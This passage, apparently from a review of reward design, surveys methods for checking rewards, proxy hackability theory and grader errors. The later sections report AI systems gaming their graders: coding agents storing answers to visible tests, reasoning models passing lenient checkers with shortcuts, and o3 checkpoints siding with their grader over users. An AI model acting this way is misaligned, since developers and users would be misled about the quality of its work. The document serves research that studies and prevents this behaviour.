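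The comparison somewhat favors the coefficient. The researchers generated the ranking from the task's true score, so it contained no human mistakes, and they didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce a ranking. Three participants made every choice correctly without help.

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They asked 11 practitioners to choose the eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft. All of them could see the returns for pairs of landings that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

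Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore also developed a smooth version of the coefficient that an algorithm can maximise directly. It replaces each pair's contribution with

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the score responds to a difference. The result always lies between −1 and 1, which limits the damage that one mistaken comparison can do. In three simulated tasks, reward models trained this way did as well as or better than models trained with the usual method.

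The coefficient can also compare two rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with the simulator's own reward. On a walking task, the five methods it tested scored between 0.26 and 0.72. This comparison, like EPIC, requires a reward that people already trust.

### Labelling runs instead of reading formulas

People can check a temporal-logic formula by labelling runs as acceptable or unacceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such labels to find the formula itself. Their method works as follows:

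1. The user labels ten runs.
2. Software lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels.
3. It picks two of these formulas and searches for a run that satisfies one and breaks the other.
4. The user labels that run, and the software deletes every formula that disagrees.
5. It repeats the last two steps until no run can separate the remaining formulas.

Suppose two of the candidates for the fire-door rule are F close, meaning the agent closes the door at some point, and G(open → F close), meaning it closes the door after every opening. The software could show the user a run in which the agent opens the door, closes it, opens it again and leaves it open. If the user rejects this run, the software can eliminate F close. The user doesn't have to read either formula or think of a case that distinguishes them.

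Having software find the bad plan is an advantage over asking people to approve a formula, because reviewers often stop after imagining one good plan. The process can also be quick. If every label eliminated half the candidates, 23 labels would reduce 5.1 million formulas to one.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, including six for DoorKey. When the method compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could invent any sequence of events and 12.5 when the sequences had to be possible in a particular environment. When it compared candidates in the default order and stopped after failing to separate its current formula from three others, it succeeded in only half of the runs limited to possible sequences.

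Random testing exposed only three of 135 wrong formulas, although the researchers checked each one against 60 random runs in the environments. Random agents rarely produced the behaviour that would have revealed the errors. An engineer who saw nothing wrong in 60 such runs would have learned very little about whether the formula was right.

The user could also give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Incorrect hints could make the software search the wrong set of formulas, which reduced success to between 54% and 74%.

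In the experiments, a program labelled every run correctly. Real users would make mistakes, and one wrong label permanently eliminates the correct formula. If a person labels each run correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 16 labels are right is only 44%. The method also guarantees success only if the correct formula is in the set it searches. In the experiments, the researchers set the limit on formula size just above the size of the target formula.

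Formulas that agree in one environment may disagree in another. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up the key to get through the locked door, so no label can separate "reach the tile" from "pick up the key, then reach the tile". In a building where the door is already unlocked, an agent that sensibly walks straight through to the tile would satisfy the first formula but not the second.

### What experts do by trial and error

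Most designers don't run any of these checks. They write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way.

A reward can overfit, working well with the algorithm used to tune it but badly with others. Booth and colleagues tested thousands of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task and measured how long the trained agents went without being hungry. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, some rewards that had worked well now worked badly, and the rankings of rewards before and after were largely uncorrelated.

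The researchers also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on this task. The experts had to choose only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 68% overfitted their rewards and, more seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted.

Many experts had treated the reward as a rating of how good each situation was. These made-up values show why that can fail:

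| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fed, thirsty or not | 1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

With these ratings, the best policy is never to eat, even though their order looks sensible and being fed has the highest rating. Suppose the agent eats for 10 steps, becomes thirsty, and takes 5 steps to reach the water and another 5 to return to the food. It earns 10 − 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 over 20 steps, or 0.375 per step. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step.

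Trial and error might catch this mistake if the agent learned to stay by the water. But a weak algorithm might not find that policy during a short test, and the designer would then approve a reward that fails when someone trains a better agent on it. Comparing the returns of the two plans would reveal the fault without any training.

Knox and colleagues think two uses of trial and error are reasonable. A designer can use it to tune reward shaping, as long as the shaping stays separate from the task reward. A designer can also change the task reward after seeing behaviour that reveals something about what people want. Changing the task reward only because the agent isn't learning is different, since this changes the problem to suit the algorithm.

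### From objectives to weights

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose replacing trial and error with a fixed procedure. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For example, asking why "avoid traffic" matters leads to "minimise time". The designer then finds a measure for each basic objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

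The designer then removes redundant measurements, using a diagram of which measurements affect which. A measurement counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if everything that directly causes it is covered. If hard braking were the only cause of both discomfort and brake wear, including hard braking in the reward would cover both. Given a cost for each measurement, an algorithm finds the lowest-cost set that covers everything the designer wants to account for.

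Finally, the designer answers questions about imaginary trips to set the weights. Suppose the reward subtracts w₁ for each minute and w₂ for each hard stop. One trip takes 20 minutes with three hard stops, and another takes 26 minutes with one. Preferring the second means that

26w₁ + w₂ < 20w₁ + 3w₂

so w₂ must be more than 3w₁. In other words, avoiding one hard stop is worth more than three minutes. The next question might test whether it's worth more than six. Each answer removes part of the range of possible weights, and the software chooses questions that remove a large part whatever the answer is.

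The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of measurements and κ = nR ÷ ε. R is the size of the initial range of weights, and ε is the acceptable error. With five measurements, a range of 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give the exact number of questions. Greater precision requires few extra questions, since halving the error adds only about one per measurement, times the same constant.

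This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The person's preferences must fit a weighted sum, which rules out, for example, caring much more about a second hard stop than the first. Every answer must also be consistent with the same weights. Shi and Knox describe the remaining range of weights as free of conflicts, but this is because the software skips any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. If the person answers one question wrongly, the software discards the correct weights, and no later contradiction reveals the error. Asking some questions twice would take little effort and help catch such errors.

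The paper reports no experiments. Its example shows how hard the earlier steps can be, because it measures "minimise collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. A car that braked hard to avoid a child would score badly, while one that rolled slowly into the child could score well.

Replacing outcomes with their causes creates a related risk. A designer might decide that the distance to the car ahead accounts for collisions, and so reward the car for keeping its distance. Knox and colleagues' first check flags this kind of reward because it encourages a way of driving instead of measuring the result. The diagram protects against this only if it includes every important cause of collisions.

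### Considerations that nobody listed

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote rewards for familiar types of terrain. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain detector's output is meaningless, so the reward becomes arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. The mistake is that nobody considered lava, and every number in the reward could still be exactly what the designer intended.

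Suppose a hospital wants a robot to deliver medicine at night. The robot's reward covers delivery time, collisions and battery use, but not noise. Only some of the checks could reveal this omission.

| Check | Could it reveal the missing term for noise? |
|---|---|
| Loop test, simplification or EPIC | No, unless the engineer has a correct reward for EPIC to compare with |
| Knox and colleagues' list of questions | Yes, if a reviewer thinks of patients trying to sleep |
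| Ranking recordings of real deliveries | Yes, if some are noisy and people can hear them |
| Labelling sequences of named events | No, if no event describes noise |
| Comparing imaginary trips described by the listed measurements | No, because the descriptions leave noise out |

The recordings help because they contain information that isn't in the reward. If two deliveries take the same time and use the same power, the reward gives them equal returns, but people will prefer the quiet one. No choice of weights can remove this disagreement. If the alignment coefficient stays below 1 for all weights, the designer should replay the pairs on which the reward and the people disagree, and ask the people why they chose as they did. They may have made a mistake, or they may have rejected a delivery because its noise would wake people up.

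Muslimani and colleagues assumed in their landing study that the eight features were sufficient, so they didn't test this use. The recordings would also have to include noisy deliveries. The researchers recommend collecting varied behaviour by partly training agents on different rewards, which makes noisy deliveries more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee them.

Other methods look for considerations that people listed but didn't express clearly. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu extend their earlier work on a robot that asks for new demonstrations. The robot now shows the person two movements that differ mainly in the feature it's unsure about, such as its distance from a human, and tells the person to focus on that feature. In a user study, both the choice of questions and the explanations helped the robot recover the person's reward. But as in the earlier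 work, the robot can only ask about features on a list it already has.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) allow for a written reward that is partly wrong. They assume that it correlates to some degree with the true reward on the behaviour of an existing policy, and they train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the designer can also use the worst case to see which features the agent is most likely to neglect. For the hospital robot, the designer might learn that the agent would do badly if battery use mattered more than expected. The method couldn't identify noise as the problem unless someone had already included noise among the features.

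## Checking what the trained agent does

A reward can pass all of these checks and still produce unwanted behaviour. Often the fault appears only when engineers train an agent on the reward and watch what it does.

### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the researchers added rewards for earlier stages.

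| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingertips are close to the first brick | Up to 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carry | The arm holds the first brick and brings it closer to the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stack | One brick is on top of the other | 1 |

Every line of the reward function looks sensible. The stages are in the right order, and no earlier stage earns as much per step as stacking. Popov and colleagues note that the brick can be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm is holding it.

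While designing these rewards, they ran into several failures. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) identify that point as the brick's underside in DeepMind's article *Specification gaming*. The height of the underside is a good measure of how far the arm has lifted the brick when the brick is the right way up. But flipping over a brick 4 centimetres tall, for example, would raise its underside from 0 to 4 centimetres while the brick stayed on the table, and the arm would earn the grasping reward without holding anything.

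Anyone watching the arm would see the problem at once. It is harder to find in the code, where a reader would have to notice which point was measured and then picture the brick upside down. Someone who read only the description "at least 3 cm above the table" would have no reason to object.

In another failure, the arm kept holding the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward. Suppose 100 steps remain, and lowering and releasing the brick takes 10 steps without reward. Ignoring discounting, holding the brick earns 25 and stacking it earns 90, so someone reading the reward function would correctly conclude that stacking is the best plan. But if a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average than holding only if more than 28% of attempts succeed. An arm that succeeds on 5% of its attempts would average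 4.5 by trying to stack, compared with 25 by holding the brick.

The arm also learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, since the grasping reward didn't depend on the grip.

The trained arm eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Popov and colleagues also found that the arm could learn from the stacking reward alone, without the extra rewards, if they started each attempt at a random point along a successful run. A reader then has only one condition to check, but the method requires a person or program that can already do the task.

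### When one reward can safely replace another

The grasping reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when an agent can safely optimise a proxy. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

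Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, an agent can never lower its true return by raising its proxy return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each list gives the values of the three rooms in that order.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The proxy ignores the kitchen but never prefers a worse set of rooms |
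| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen, which is worth more |

Even the safe proxies are safe only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. In the first row, suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, scoring 0.5 under both rewards. Another policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, scoring 0.4 under the proxy and 1.4 under the true reward. The first policy scores higher under the proxy even though it is worse under the true reward.

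Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment where the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Such changes are still possible when we consider only policies with a high proxy return.

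The result is less strict for a finite list of policies, where a designer can nearly always find a different reward that is safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this part of the theory by adding a missing condition. For example, if the policies differ only in how often they clean the kitchen, a reward can only rank them from most to least cleaning, from least to most, or all equally. Any two rewards that don't rank them all equally must therefore put them in the same order or in reverse order.

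Designers therefore can't expect to find a simplified reward that is safe against every possible policy. But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent will find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also cite experiments in which Pan and co-workers deliberately built flawed proxies for several environments. Optimising those proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

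### Limiting how far the agent departs from known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

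In DoorKey, suppose the base policy reaches the tile at step 50 of 100, which earns 0.55 under the default reward. An agent that repeats the key loop until the last step earns 0.10, which is less than the base policy earns, so it is reward hacking. An agent that earns 0.60 when it could have earned 0.82 is not reward hacking, because it still earns more than the base policy.

The robust training method that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026 builds on this definition. They prove that a policy's true reward exceeds the base policy's by at least

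r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

where r is the correlation, P is the policy's average proxy reward, and D measures how much the situations it visits differ from those the base policy visits. The rewards are scaled so that, under the base policy, the proxy averages 0 and both rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

With r = 0.7, a policy with P = 1 and D = 5 has a lower bound of −0.73, so it might be much worse than the base policy. A policy with P = 0.8 and D = 1 has a lower bound of 0.13. The second policy earns less proxy reward, but it is certain to improve on the base policy if the assumed correlation is right. But nobody knows the correlation in advance, and Liu and colleagues chose it by trying several values.

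Naming the features made the method easier to understand but less robust when the list was incomplete. The researchers tested the method with and without named features, using proxy rewards that left something out. In a pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy covered infections but not political costs, which had equal weight in the true reward. When the evaluation included the missing features, worst-case performance fell for the version with named features and hardly changed for the other.

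### Programs that grade language models

Many language models now train on rewards computed by programs. A unit test runs code on a sample input and checks the output, while an answer checker compares a model's answer with a stored one. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These graders are ordinary code that an engineer can read, whereas a rubric needs a model as judge.

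Tests can still accept wrong work. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. The audit found that the tests accepted an incorrect repair in 28.5% of the tasks.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far visible tests overstate an agent's success. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written instructions also required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would combine both in one query.

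The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One of them, Claude Code, did 43 to 48 percentage points worse on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its search for solutions. The gap generally grew with program size. It was at most 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some programs of more than 25,000 lines. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

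Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary error. For example, an agent may try to build a complete database but produce features that don't work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were part of the cause. In other cases, agents clearly avoided the task by storing answers to the visible tests. In either case, a developer who relied on the visible tests would overestimate the program's quality.

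Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, found that tests in the prompt can influence a model even when it is told not to use them. Without seeing the tests, five small models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of 148 hard programming tasks on the first try. When the prompt included all the tests, they solved 37.2% to 54.7%, including in runs where the prompt told them not to use the tests. Tests can also clarify a vague task, so the improvement doesn't measure cheating. Because the study changed only the prompts, it can't show how training on tests affects models.

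*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) provides more direct evidence about training. Models had to infer a logical rule from examples, but the grader checked only whether their answer classified those examples correctly. Suppose the examples are numbered doors and the rule is that red doors are locked. A model could pass without finding the rule by writing "doors 2 and 5 are locked". The paper's stricter grader changes the names in the task while keeping its logical structure. If doors 2 and 5 become doors 7 and 9, the rule still works but the list is wrong.

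Reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, used such shortcuts, while models without this training, such as GPT-4.5, did not. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the controlled training experiments are better evidence. In those experiments, training with the lenient grader produced the shortcuts, and training with the stricter one eliminated them.

### Measuring the grader and the true objective together

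Researchers can rarely calculate the true reward during training, but Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where they could. A language model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and there were only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer could work out exactly which features had determined each decision.

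The true score rewards an explanation for including the relevant features and leaving out the others. One flawed grader checked only whether the listed features were enough to determine the decision. If three features matter and the model lists those three plus five others, the explanation gets full marks from that grader. But only 3/8 of the listed features are relevant, so the true score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 ÷ (0.375 + 1), or about 0.55.

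| Training | Score from the grader | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 0.731 |
| Exact grader | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Grader checks that the listed features are sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Grader checks only that relevant features are present | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Grader checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the sufficiency grader, the problem was that the model learned to list about eight features. With the decision-only grader, the model already named the right decision almost every time, so competing answers usually earned identical rewards, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

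Arunkumar and colleagues had also tested the graders on pairs of sample explanations before training. The sufficiency grader preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the decision-only grader did no better than chance. Together with a short trial run, these tests predicted the kind of failure each grader would cause but not its severity. In ten further runs with the sufficiency grader under different conditions, the model always ended with a lower true score than with the exact grader, though by varying amounts. All these experiments used small models on one kind of task.

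Most engineers see only the grader's score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training to show when that score can rise while correctness falls. For example, before training, 50% of all answers might be correct and accepted, and another 10% wrong but accepted. After training, these figures might be 40% and 45%. The average reward would have risen from 0.60 to 0.85, although fewer answers were correct. The paper proposes auditing a sample of answers and using the results to correct the training.

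### Writing the learned strategy in words

Even when people read a model's answers, they may miss a habit that appears only with certain users. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, published in November 2026, make the learned strategy readable instead of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's internal parameters. Their method leaves the parameters alone and changes the written instructions that the model receives:

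1. A language model attempts a batch of tasks using the current instructions.
2. A second, stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions.
3. The system keeps the new instructions for further testing if they earn more reward on the same tasks.
4. It repeats the process and finally returns the instructions with the highest average reward on separate tasks.

This method, if applied to the original DoorKey reward, might produce instructions to pick up and drop the key until time had nearly run out. A reader wouldn't have to work out this behavior from a table of rewards and a time limit.

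Biddulph and Carroll tested the method with three deliberately flawed rewards. One favoured wrong answers that a hint in the question pointed to. Another favoured agreeing with delusional beliefs, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. The third discouraged the model from criticising its own answer to a word puzzle. When the optimised instructions led to frequent hacking, they usually described the strategy clearly. A language model monitor detected the strategy more often in these instructions than in the written reasoning of models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

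The researchers then had a language model delete the parts of the instructions that described the hack. Hacking decreased and the true reward rose. But they had told the model which hack to remove, so the test didn't show whether an editor could find an unfamiliar hack as reliably.

The method also doesn't guarantee that a model trained in the usual way will learn the strategy the instructions describe. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions produced as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the trained model may have learned something that the instructions left out. Biddulph and Carroll reduced this problem in some cases by showing the rewriting model sample answers from a trained model. Instructions may omit bad behaviour that the model would show without being told to. In most experiments, Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the rewriting model to look for hacks,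 and every experiment involved simple hacks and used the same model to attempt the tasks.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Sometimes the reward is correct and the agent still learns to pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training.

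When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common.

Watching the agent in the training levels would not have revealed the problem, because running to the end and collecting the coin looked the same there. Engineers had to test the agent with the coin somewhere else, so they first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

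A language model might similarly learn to seek its grader's approval instead of helping its users. If the grader rewards helpful answers throughout training, the two goals lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the goals by changing what models believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

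This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please its grader. It comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't show how strong this tendency is in released models. If a model does pursue its grader's approval, people can learn more about its likely behaviour by reading the grader's code. But mistakes in that code are also more worrying, because the model would have a motive to exploit any that readers missed.

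### Repairing a reward after it fails

When something goes wrong, engineers can find and change the faulty line in an explicit reward, whereas a neural reward has no such line. Popov and colleagues, for example, could trace the flipped brick to a single reference point.

A repair may prevent only the failure that prompted it. Suppose the brick is 4 centimetres tall and 8 centimetres long, and the engineer changes the reference point from its underside to its centre. The arm can no longer earn the grasping reward by turning the brick upside down, since the centre is then only 2 centimetres above the table. But it can earn the reward by standing the brick on end, which raises the centre to 4 centimetres. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest corner would prevent both tricks, and an engineer who understood why the first one worked might choose this repair immediately. Even then, a brick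 thrown into the air would count as grasped for a few steps.

The stricter grader in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* is a good example of a broad repair. It tests whether a rule still works when the names change, as every real rule must, so its designers didn't have to list the possible shortcuts. But Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a repaired reward remains hackable, in their strict sense, unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does or is indifferent among them.

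*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for its repair method. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. In DoorKey, this could rule out the key loop if the reference agent walked directly to the tile. It wouldn't ensure that the agent closes the fire door if the reference agent also left it open.

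Researchers are also developing ways to diagnose rewards that nobody wrote down. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's answers before and after training and infer a reward that would explain the change. They then split this reward into features that people can interpret by reading the answers where each feature is strongest. The inferred rewards correlated with the ones used in training at 0.89 or higher.

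To find the features responsible for hacking, the method compares known examples of hacking with ordinary answers. It flags any feature whose contribution to the reward in the hacked examples is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, if a feature normally contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 in the hacked examples, it is three standard deviations above normal and is flagged. Engineers can then repair a reward hidden inside a neural network, which reduces the advantage of writing the reward explicitly. But they need examples of each kind of hacking before they can look for its cause.

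*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the grader before training, which means giving it many varied answers and looking for wrong ones that it accepts. Engineers can also run a stricter version of the grader and inspect the answers that the two versions grade differently. This comparison can reveal failures that no agent has produced yet, but not a mistake that both versions share, such as failing to check whether the fire door is closed.

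After each repair, engineers have to retrain the agent and watch it again, because the new reward may favour behaviour that the old one did not. They can easily miss rare failures. If the new agent misbehaves in one run in 1,000, engineers who watch 500 independent runs have about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong.
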